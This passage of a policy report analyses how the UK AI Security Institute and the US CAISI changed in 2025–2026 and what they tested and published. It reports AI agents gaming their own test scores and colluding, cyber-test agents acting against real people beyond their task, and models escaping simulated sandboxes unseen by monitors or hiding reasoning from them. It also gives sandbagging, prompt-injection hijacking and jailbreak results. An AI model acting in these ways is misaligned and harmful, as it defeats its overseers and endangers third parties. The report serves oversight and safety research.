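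For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests for spontaneous sandbagging. It found none, but cautioned that the monitor might miss a model that did not write down its intentions. Models could sandbag when told to. In a few cases, a model noticed it was being tested and behaved differently. AISI also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

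AISI also funds outside research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million from the government and partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Beaumont reported that AISI's grant programmes together had attracted thousands of proposals, and that a new partnership with Google DeepMind would cover alignment and the monitoring of models' written reasoning. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that alignment was "something we are supporting in particular", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

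In August 2026 AISI reported a safety failure in one of its cyber tests. It had given AI agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. AISI resumed most testing around the start of October, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Nobody had meant the agents to attack anyone, so this was a safety failure in a security test, and AISI can hardly run such tests without also working on safety.

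### Bias and wider social effects

The 2023 plan mentioned techniques for analysing training data for bias and ways to reduce "filter bubbles", in which people see only views they already hold. Neither subject appears among AISI's current areas of risk. The society section of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers politics, emotional dependence and critical infrastructure, but not discrimination. Michael Birtwistle's worry that nobody would take over the work is therefore still reasonable. Kyle pointed to other programmes in the department, but they did not have AISI's early access to frontier models.

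AISI continued more of its other work on society than the 2025 announcement suggested it would. Kyle had said that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech, yet it went on studying how chatbots affect political opinions. In a study with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*, AISI found that larger models persuaded people more, and that training a model specifically to persuade had an even greater effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

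In a separate, more reassuring experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet, and did not end up with more false beliefs. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election.

In another survey, of 2,028 people, a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and 4% did so daily. This research continued into 2026. In June, AISI published a test of whether AI systems say they are AI when users ask. AISI dropped bias as a subject but kept several others that are hard to call security in the ordinary sense.

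### Money, staff and a new place in government

The institute began with the £100 million that the government had put into the Frontier AI Taskforce. DSIT promised to keep annual funding at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. The promise doesn't show how much the institute later received, and Lloyd gave no figures when a member of the Lords asked in March 2026 how the government was strengthening the institute's resources.

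In November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The office did not say how much of either sum would go to AISI, so neither figure can be treated as the institute's budget. Protecting thousands of schools and hospitals could easily cost more than testing models.

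Staff numbers are also incomplete. The technical team had passed 30 people by May 2024. By 2025 the institute called itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, and Beaumont wrote that it was growing, but did not say by how much. Without a count for each team, outsiders cannot tell whether more staff were working on loss of control or the institute was only publishing more about it.

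When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, his government disbanded DSIT and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", and asked the government to make sure that AISI would not lose momentum. The move gave the institute more direct access to the prime minister, and may also have made it easier for a prime minister to influence what it publishes.

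### Scrutiny in Parliament

MPs have worried more about the institute's lack of power than about its name. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. According to Westminster Brief, she asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that some of those images were already illegal. Dodds was right that testing alone cannot prevent such images, because AISI can tell a company about a problem but cannot block a release.

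The institute's access to models was at issue in September. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and says the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised this with Burnham in the Commons. Whatever happened then, the institute later tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The episode still illustrates how much the institute depends on companies' goodwill for access, and changing its name cannot change that.

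In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together for five days to manipulate their own test scores. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post. The incident prompted the chair of a UK Parliament committee to ask the government what companies had to report in such cases, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

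AISI itself has not asked for powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, the institute offered to help companies develop good practice that might later become formal standards, and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". DSIT gave the institute the same position in 2023.

### A study of monitoring, December 2026

Companies often use one AI model to watch another. The monitor reads the other model's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can stop an action before it does harm. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study for AISI, that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The institute had predicted the problem in May.

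The Chinese news site ifeng gave the main figures the next day, in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026):

- **Unwritten reasoning.** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning has nothing to read in such cases.
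- **Control over what it writes.** Recent models were better than older ones at leaving out particular content when testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- **Escapes.** Testers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. In the weakest one, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for models tested earlier.

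The last figure excludes the 64% of the model's runs in which it refused, and AISI tested a version with the safety protections switched off. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI concluded that monitoring was still useful but saw no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

AISI published this finding, although critics had thought a security institute might keep such results quiet. It also named two of the models, whereas it had named none in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* a year earlier. It withheld the name of the developer of the newest model, which it called DERWENT. Chinese readers had the results within a day, in an article whose name for the institute contains *anquan*. The word can mean either safety or security, so readers could not tell from the name which of the two the institute worked on.

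### The letter of 29 November 2026

Three days before that study appeared, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham. The government listed it the next day as AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) quotes them as saying there were "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe.

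De Zoete and Burnikell were mainly concerned that companies increasingly use AI to build their next AI systems. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If this continues, AI systems could do more of the work while people become less able to check it. De Zoete and Burnikell said they were "highly uncertain", but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them.

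The letter also drew on AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model missed 19% of known safety violations when it reviewed records of another model's behaviour, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. In 85% of runs, it suspected that it was being tested. People cannot easily catch the violations it misses. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and staff there read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records that an automated system had flagged.

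AISI published its *Technical primer* on the subject on the same day as the letter. The primer is more reserved, stating that people still set research priorities and judge the results, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

This was a warning about safety from a body named for security, which is strong evidence that the new name did not stop the institute from working on safety or speaking about it. The subject was not new to the institute either. In 2023, DSIT listed whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones among the institute's possible early tests. The people at the institute probably matter more here than its name. Geoffrey Irving, who has been its chief scientist, gave a far bleaker view than the letter in October. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gave a personal estimate of about 50% for the chance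 that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone.

The letter is weaker evidence of the institute's independence. Burnham asked AISI to publish it on the afternoon he called for an international agreement on human control of AI, and the letter supported his case. A prime minister who wanted to reassure investors could have left it unpublished. The accidents of 2026 had also made loss of control hard for any government to ignore, so the letter cannot show whether a narrower remit would have mattered in a year with fewer accidents.

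### Work that nobody outside can see

AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims because the work is sensitive. Its research agenda leaves out details of its work on dual-use science, which includes some of the most dangerous subjects it studies. Beaumont mentioned several exercises with national security partners in 2025 but not the results. If the renaming led AISI to move staff or money towards secret work, the public record might show little sign of it.

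The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) confirms that the institute both publishes research and works with the security agencies, but the balance between the two is unknown. If the share of staff time spent on work AISI never publishes had risen sharply since February 2025, the critics would have a much stronger case than they can make from the institute's reports.

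Projects that never began leave even less trace. For example, AISI might have tested whether frontier models treat benefit claimants differently by race, or offered a joint exercise to a Chinese laboratory. If someone proposed such a project after February 2025 and a manager decided it no longer fitted the remit, there would be no paper to count and perhaps no written refusal. Kyle's letter at least records the decision on bias. There is no such document for cooperation with countries outside Britain's alliances, and the absence of a project could equally mean that nobody in London or Beijing wanted one.

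## Did the American institute turn toward security or toward industry?

The American institute tests models from more companies than it did in 2024, but since June 2026 White House officials have restricted what it may publish. Some observers think its changes show that the Trump administration drew AI testing into national security. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, notes an "apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security. Others think the changes show that business interests prevailed. Paulo Carvao (2025), of Harvard, wrote a month after the June 2025 renaming that American policy was turning from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

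If Carvao's reading is right, we would expect the government to have tested American models less and avoided interfering with the companies. If the security reading is right, we would expect testing to have continued, with intelligence agencies taking over more of it and fewer results reaching the public. Several events of 2026 fit neither reading well, because their main effect was to give the president's own staff more control.

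### Agreements with companies

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements allow the government to test models before and after their public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI action plan. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

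The tests focus on cyber, biological and chemical risk. CAISI runs them with a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. The Biden administration set up TRAINS in November 2024 with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, so the American institute was already working on national security before Trump returned to office and before it was renamed.

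The administration could have let the agreements lapse but signed more of them, which suggests it cared about more than speed. But the agreements are all voluntary, and no company has to act on what the testers find. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody else in the federal government has to listen to the testers either.

Public accountability was also weaker before 2025 than Carvao's contrast suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had no provision for informing the public about the tests. The American and British institutes voluntarily published results of joint tests in 2024.

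Carvao's reading fits the rest of CAISI's work better. NIST, its parent body, lists an initiative on standards for AI agents, meant to help people adopt them "with confidence", and an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. Other publications cover the statistics of AI tests and the monitoring of systems after their release. Companies find such work useful because customers buy more readily when they know how a product was tested. NIST has long done the same kind of work for other industries.

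### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-known publication is *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. Under Trump's AI action plan of July 2025, CAISI was to study whether Chinese models reproduce the Communist Party's talking points and censorship.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some its own, and ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers.

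| Subject | What CAISI found |
|---|---|
| Software and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Hijacking of agents | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaks | With a common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests; the American models answered 8% |
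| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |

In the hijacking tests, the malicious instructions were in material the agent read while working. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise some emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran malware.

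Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In a blog post that October, Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected that NIST had turned the ordinary weaknesses of open models into a security scare. He also pointed out that CAISI had found no hidden code or data theft.

Hartford was right about the limits of the evidence. CAISI ran the models on its own servers, so it could test how they behaved, but not what DeepSeek does with the data of people who use its app. The cost comparison had little to do with security, and CAISI did not test whether the American models repeated US government narratives. So the choice of what to test served rivalry with China. The results on hijacking and jailbreaks are still useful to anyone who runs these models, including people in China.

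CAISI continued to test Chinese models. In November 2025 it evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

CAISI compares models this way by combining results from many tasks into one score. A model that scores 400 points more than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves half of a set of equally difficult tasks, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 10 to 1 and it solves about 91% of them.

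### A dismissed director and a deleted announcement

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. Officials in Washington who had paid little attention to AI testing began to compete to control it. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who favoured the industry.

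That month Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Defense Department had responded by labeling it a supply chain risk. Chris Fall replaced Burns but resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

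Also around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage CAISI jointly with the Commerce Department. Reuters took this from a report in The Information, which cited a senior Commerce official. Since Lutnick invited them, this was not simply a White House takeover. He may have wanted allies in the fight over who would run AI testing.

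The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then became part of that fight. CAISI's staff had to take down the announcement page within days, and nobody told them why, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). According to Gold's CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, the reason was that the White House thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. Gold's sources also said that the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings.

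### The pause in public reports

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a new way of dealing with models that have advanced cyber abilities:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations. The NSA collects foreign communications for the government and protects its most sensitive networks.
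2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners.

The order rules out any compulsory licence. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but only as one of several bodies. CAISI had already been testing models for cyber risk, and some officials told The Wall Street Journal that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

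The Journal was the first to report, on 9 June, that White House officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article. Officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing results inside the government. Asked about the change, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

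The worry about misuse is a good reason to withhold some findings, such as a method for getting a model to attack a bank, but a weaker reason to stop public reports altogether. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* showed in December 2025 that an institute can publish success rates on cyber and biological tests while withholding the dangerous details.

On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios that they should let CAISI resume publishing "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and hoped the two bodies would work together. He also praised CAISI's work on DeepSeek for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". The full title of the accompanying press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), also mentions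 America's "Competitive Edge". Budd was using competitiveness to argue for publication, which security officials had stopped, whereas Carvao had expected competitiveness to work against public accountability.

### What CAISI published after June

The pause was only partial. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and called it probably the most capable downloadable model at the time of its release. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), puts its overall abilities level with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models, but it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other downloadable Chinese models that CAISI had tested. The assessment is more balanced than Lutnick's account of DeepSeek.

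Six days later the American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers two kinds of test on another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. In the first, the model received details of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and had to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

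In the second test, models attacked a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability.

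Moonshot planned to let people download Kimi K3 by 27 July, four days after the institutes published their results. Its engineers could therefore read about the model's weak safeguards before then. The two security institutes published a warning that a Chinese developer could use, when they might have told it nothing. They were probably more concerned with warning American and British users.

NIST's list also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. CAISI is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help AI gives a person with a dangerous task. So the Associated Press's claim in November that the institute has stopped publishing its research is too broad.

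However, since the June 2025 renaming, every assessment of a particular model that NIST lists has been of a Chinese one, with American models included only for comparison. CAISI has tested American models before their release, under agreements with five companies, but has published no separate report on any of these models. The public can read about Kimi K3's weak safeguards but has to rely on OpenAI or the British institute to learn about weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This protects American companies from embarrassment, whether or not the officials who ordered the pause intended it.

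### The controls on Mythos

In the same month, the administration took its toughest action against an AI company. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and on Fable, the version for the general public, because it feared people could get around their safeguards. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until it settled the matter with the government. At about the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to partners the government had approved. Both companies objected. Neither action looks like industry promotion, since the government was keeping leading American products off the market.

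CAISI had little influence on these decisions, according to Transformer. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the withdrawal, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The decision then depended on a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Transformer also reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

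### The unpublished framework and the voluntary pact

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for testing models before release. An official confirmed that they finished on time but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to resemble the tests already under way, and that companies without an invitation would struggle to decide whether to take part.

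By 10 September the White House had still not released the framework, CBS News (2026) reported. The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies to obtain it a week earlier. The group suspects that the administration could use secret tests to hide corruption or manipulate AI models, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. No public evidence shows that it has done so, though outsiders cannot check. The two sides reached an agreement on documents later that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then refused to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

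The security argument for secrecy applies to only part of the framework. An attacker could learn something from the classified tests, and a developer who knew them might train a model to pass. But the framework also covers how companies join, how long the government keeps access and who counts as a trusted partner. Officials could publish those rules without revealing the tests.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the arrangement because the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation suggests that research centres the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should check the assessments. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. The federation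 also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. With both changes, the NSA's tests would still be classified and the government would still make the final decision.

In September, after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump asked the leading companies to sign a voluntary safety pact and undertake "tremendous self-policing". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. This is the clearest case of industry promotion among the events of 2026, because Trump responded to a safety problem by leaving the solution to the companies that had caused it.

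### Closer to the White House, with little money

In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar". Clayton oversees the American intelligence agencies, but Trump asked him to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the country's lead in AI. The appointment therefore supports both the view that the government turned toward security and the view that it turned toward industry.

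Reuters reported on 12 October that three senior officials from the institute, which Trump's order on "super intelligence" had just renamed, would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make decisions on AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The institute remains part of the Commerce Department.

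Critics of this arrangement fear that officials could change or tone down the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Because the arrangement is informal, Congress cannot easily find out who saw a finding first or who asked for a change. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already warned in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

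Others think that closeness to Trump could bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money. The controls on Mythos support the point about influence, since CAISI had tested the model but others decided on the controls without giving its results much weight. Kratsios and Cairncross take part in such decisions, and officials who work for them may be heard. But those officials may hesitate to bring bad news about a company that the president likes, and Burns's dismissal showed them how quickly they could lose their jobs.

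The institute needs the money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funds at about $15 million, because it counts half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It says Britain spends almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. CAISI had about 30 staff when Gold wrote, and the British institute had three times as many.

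By November, the institute's closeness to the White House had not brought it a larger budget, which Congress controls. One bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise its funding to $20 million and give it a basis in law, making it harder for a president to abolish. A draft of a larger bill would authorise $100 million, move the institute out of NIST and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models.

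OpenAI has asked for the institute to have more money and support, and Gold found that much of the industry wanted it to be the government's main contact for testing. Companies may prefer a small technical body they know to the NSA, but their support is still evidence against the idea that the White House sidelined the institute at the industry's request.

### Which reading fits best

The table gives the main effect of each event.

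| Event in 2026 | Main effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| April: White House removes Burns | Presidential control | People linked it to the dispute with Anthropic |
| April: Kratsios and Cairncross invited to co-manage CAISI | Presidential control | Authority moves from a department to the president's staff |
| May: three new testing agreements | Security | Testers look for national security risks before release |
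| May: deletion of the announcement | Presidential control | The White House wanted its own order to come first |
| June: classified cyber tests | Security | The NSA decides which models the government should see early |
| June: pause in public reports | Security and presidential control | Officials feared misuse, but the pause went further than that fear required |
| June: export controls on Mythos and Fable | Security | The government restricted a leading American company |
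| August: unpublished framework | Presidential control | The secrecy covers voluntary rules as well as classified tests |
| September: voluntary company pact | Industry promotion | Companies police themselves |
| October: Clayton becomes AI czar | Security and industry promotion | An intelligence chief receives the task of keeping America's lead |
| October and November: institute officials report to the White House | Presidential control | The president's staff can see and shape the findings first |

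The institute's work fits the security reading better than the industry one. It kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical risk, it reached agreements with more companies, and the NSA took charge of the most sensitive tests. Carvao was right that public accountability would suffer, but mostly wrong about the cause. Officials who worried about attacks stopped the reports, and a senator concerned about competition later asked for them to resume.

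The promotion of industry is more visible in what the government declined to do. It required no licences, made every test voluntary and published no separate assessment of an American model. Neither security nor industry promotion explains the dismissal of Burns, the deleted web page or the informal reporting line. These make most sense as attempts by the president's staff to control a subject that had suddenly become important.

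The pause in public reports is the best American evidence for the critics' claim that a security mandate makes an institute share less. But the pause came a year after Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name and only two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, so officials were probably reacting to what the new models could do. They might well have stopped the reports even if the institute had still been called the AI Safety Institute.

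## What happened to cooperation between governments

Governments still cooperate on AI, but differently than in 2024. The ten members of the international network used to test models together, but now they mostly write advice on testing them. The United States and China held no official talks on AI in the first year of Trump's second term, but in September 2026 they agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. The order of events is fairly good evidence of which of these changes the renamings could have caused.

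### Three joint tests

When the network began in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes said that its members might test models jointly and share results from their tests at home. They carried out three joint exercises in less than a year:

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B: academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invents facts that are not in a text it has to use | Small differences in method can change the results |
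| February 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore | Two downloadable models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Safeguards vary between languages and types of harm, and AI graders are not equally reliable in every language |
| July 2025 | The same nine, led by Singapore and Britain | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks | Testers concentrated on problems of method because tests of agents were so new |

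Whether one institute can rely on another's results depends on how each runs its tests. If one team shows a model some worked examples before each question and another team does not, the same model can get different scores even though neither team has made a mistake. A government that compares those scores will draw the wrong conclusion.

The British institute continued to take part in joint testing after Peter Kyle renamed it, and helped to lead the third exercise five months later. The United States was the member absent from the second and third exercises. The claim that Washington withdrew from joint testing therefore has some basis, but it needs two corrections.

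The second exercise dates from February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office and four months before Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the American institute's name. The renaming therefore came too late to explain the absence. The new administration's dislike of the previous one's work on AI safety better explains both.

The United States stayed out of tests with nine partners, but it did continue testing with Britain, the most experienced partner. Their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 was more detailed and more sensitive than any test the whole network had run together. In November 2025, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) still listed joint testing of frontier models among American efforts at cooperation, but it relied on an American announcement from a year earlier.

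### The network's new name

The network's members met in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain took on the new role of coordinator. The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

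The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that the network would "make trust the foundation of progress". He said public trust would lead people to adopt AI, which would bring jobs and growth.

The American account, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), gives the network a more combative purpose. NIST wrote that the American institute took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had founded the network in November 2024, although the institute did not take that name until seven months later.

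The technical text that came out of San Diego, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, has none of this language. It lists eight points of agreement, all of which an engineer in Beijing could use. They include recommendations that evaluators decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, check records of the model's answers for errors, and test in several languages because safeguards may work differently in each.

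Neither government said that the British and American renamings had led to the network's. But a network "of AI Safety Institutes" no longer described its two most influential members, so this is the one change in cooperation for which the earlier renamings were probably a direct cause. Most of the other members had no such reason to drop the word:

| Member | Body | "Safety" in its English name |
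|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Yes; the government announced it in November 2025 |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Yes, in July 2026 |
| European Union | European AI Office | Never |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | Never; the French *sécurité* can mean either |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Yes, when the network changed its name |
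| Kenya | A government office, not a dedicated institute | Never |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Yes, in July 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Yes, when the network changed its name |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Until February 2025 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Until June 2025 |

Australia chose "safety" nine months after Britain dropped the word, so the British change did not start a general movement. The network also left "security" out of its new name and called itself a network for measurement. That would be an unlikely name for a group that wanted to become an alliance against China. It seems more likely that the members picked words that nobody in Washington could object to.

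### The old mission and the new one

The new name came with a narrower programme. The clearest descriptions of it are the December announcement and the papers that followed, which can be set against the clauses of the 2024 mission statement:

| Mission in 2024 | Programme since December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Advance AI safety, explain the risks to governments and society, and suggest ways to minimise harm | Strengthen the science of AI evaluation, so that people can trust and adopt AI |
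| Research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI | Research on how to measure capabilities |
| Common practices for testing, possibly with joint tests and shared results | Common practices for testing; the December announcement mentions neither joint tests nor shared results |
| Shared approaches to interpreting the results of tests | The first guide leaves out interpretation |
| Help for countries in every region and at every level of development | Advice on testing across languages and cultures, and a free guide for new evaluators |

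The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, beside another research conference, and completed their first guide. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) (the letters are the network's new initials) is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. An evaluator who follows it would work roughly like this:

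1. Decide why the test is necessary, for example to compare two models or to judge the risk that people will misuse one for cyber-attacks.
2. Define exactly what to measure, such as the ability to answer science questions at graduate level.
3. Survey the public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Avoid any on which all the best models already score near the top, and any whose questions a model may have seen in training.
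4. Compare the automated grades for a sample of answers with the judgement of people.
5. Try different instructions and settings to bring out what the model can really do. Evaluators call this capability elicitation, and without it they may take a badly worded question for a weakness in the model.

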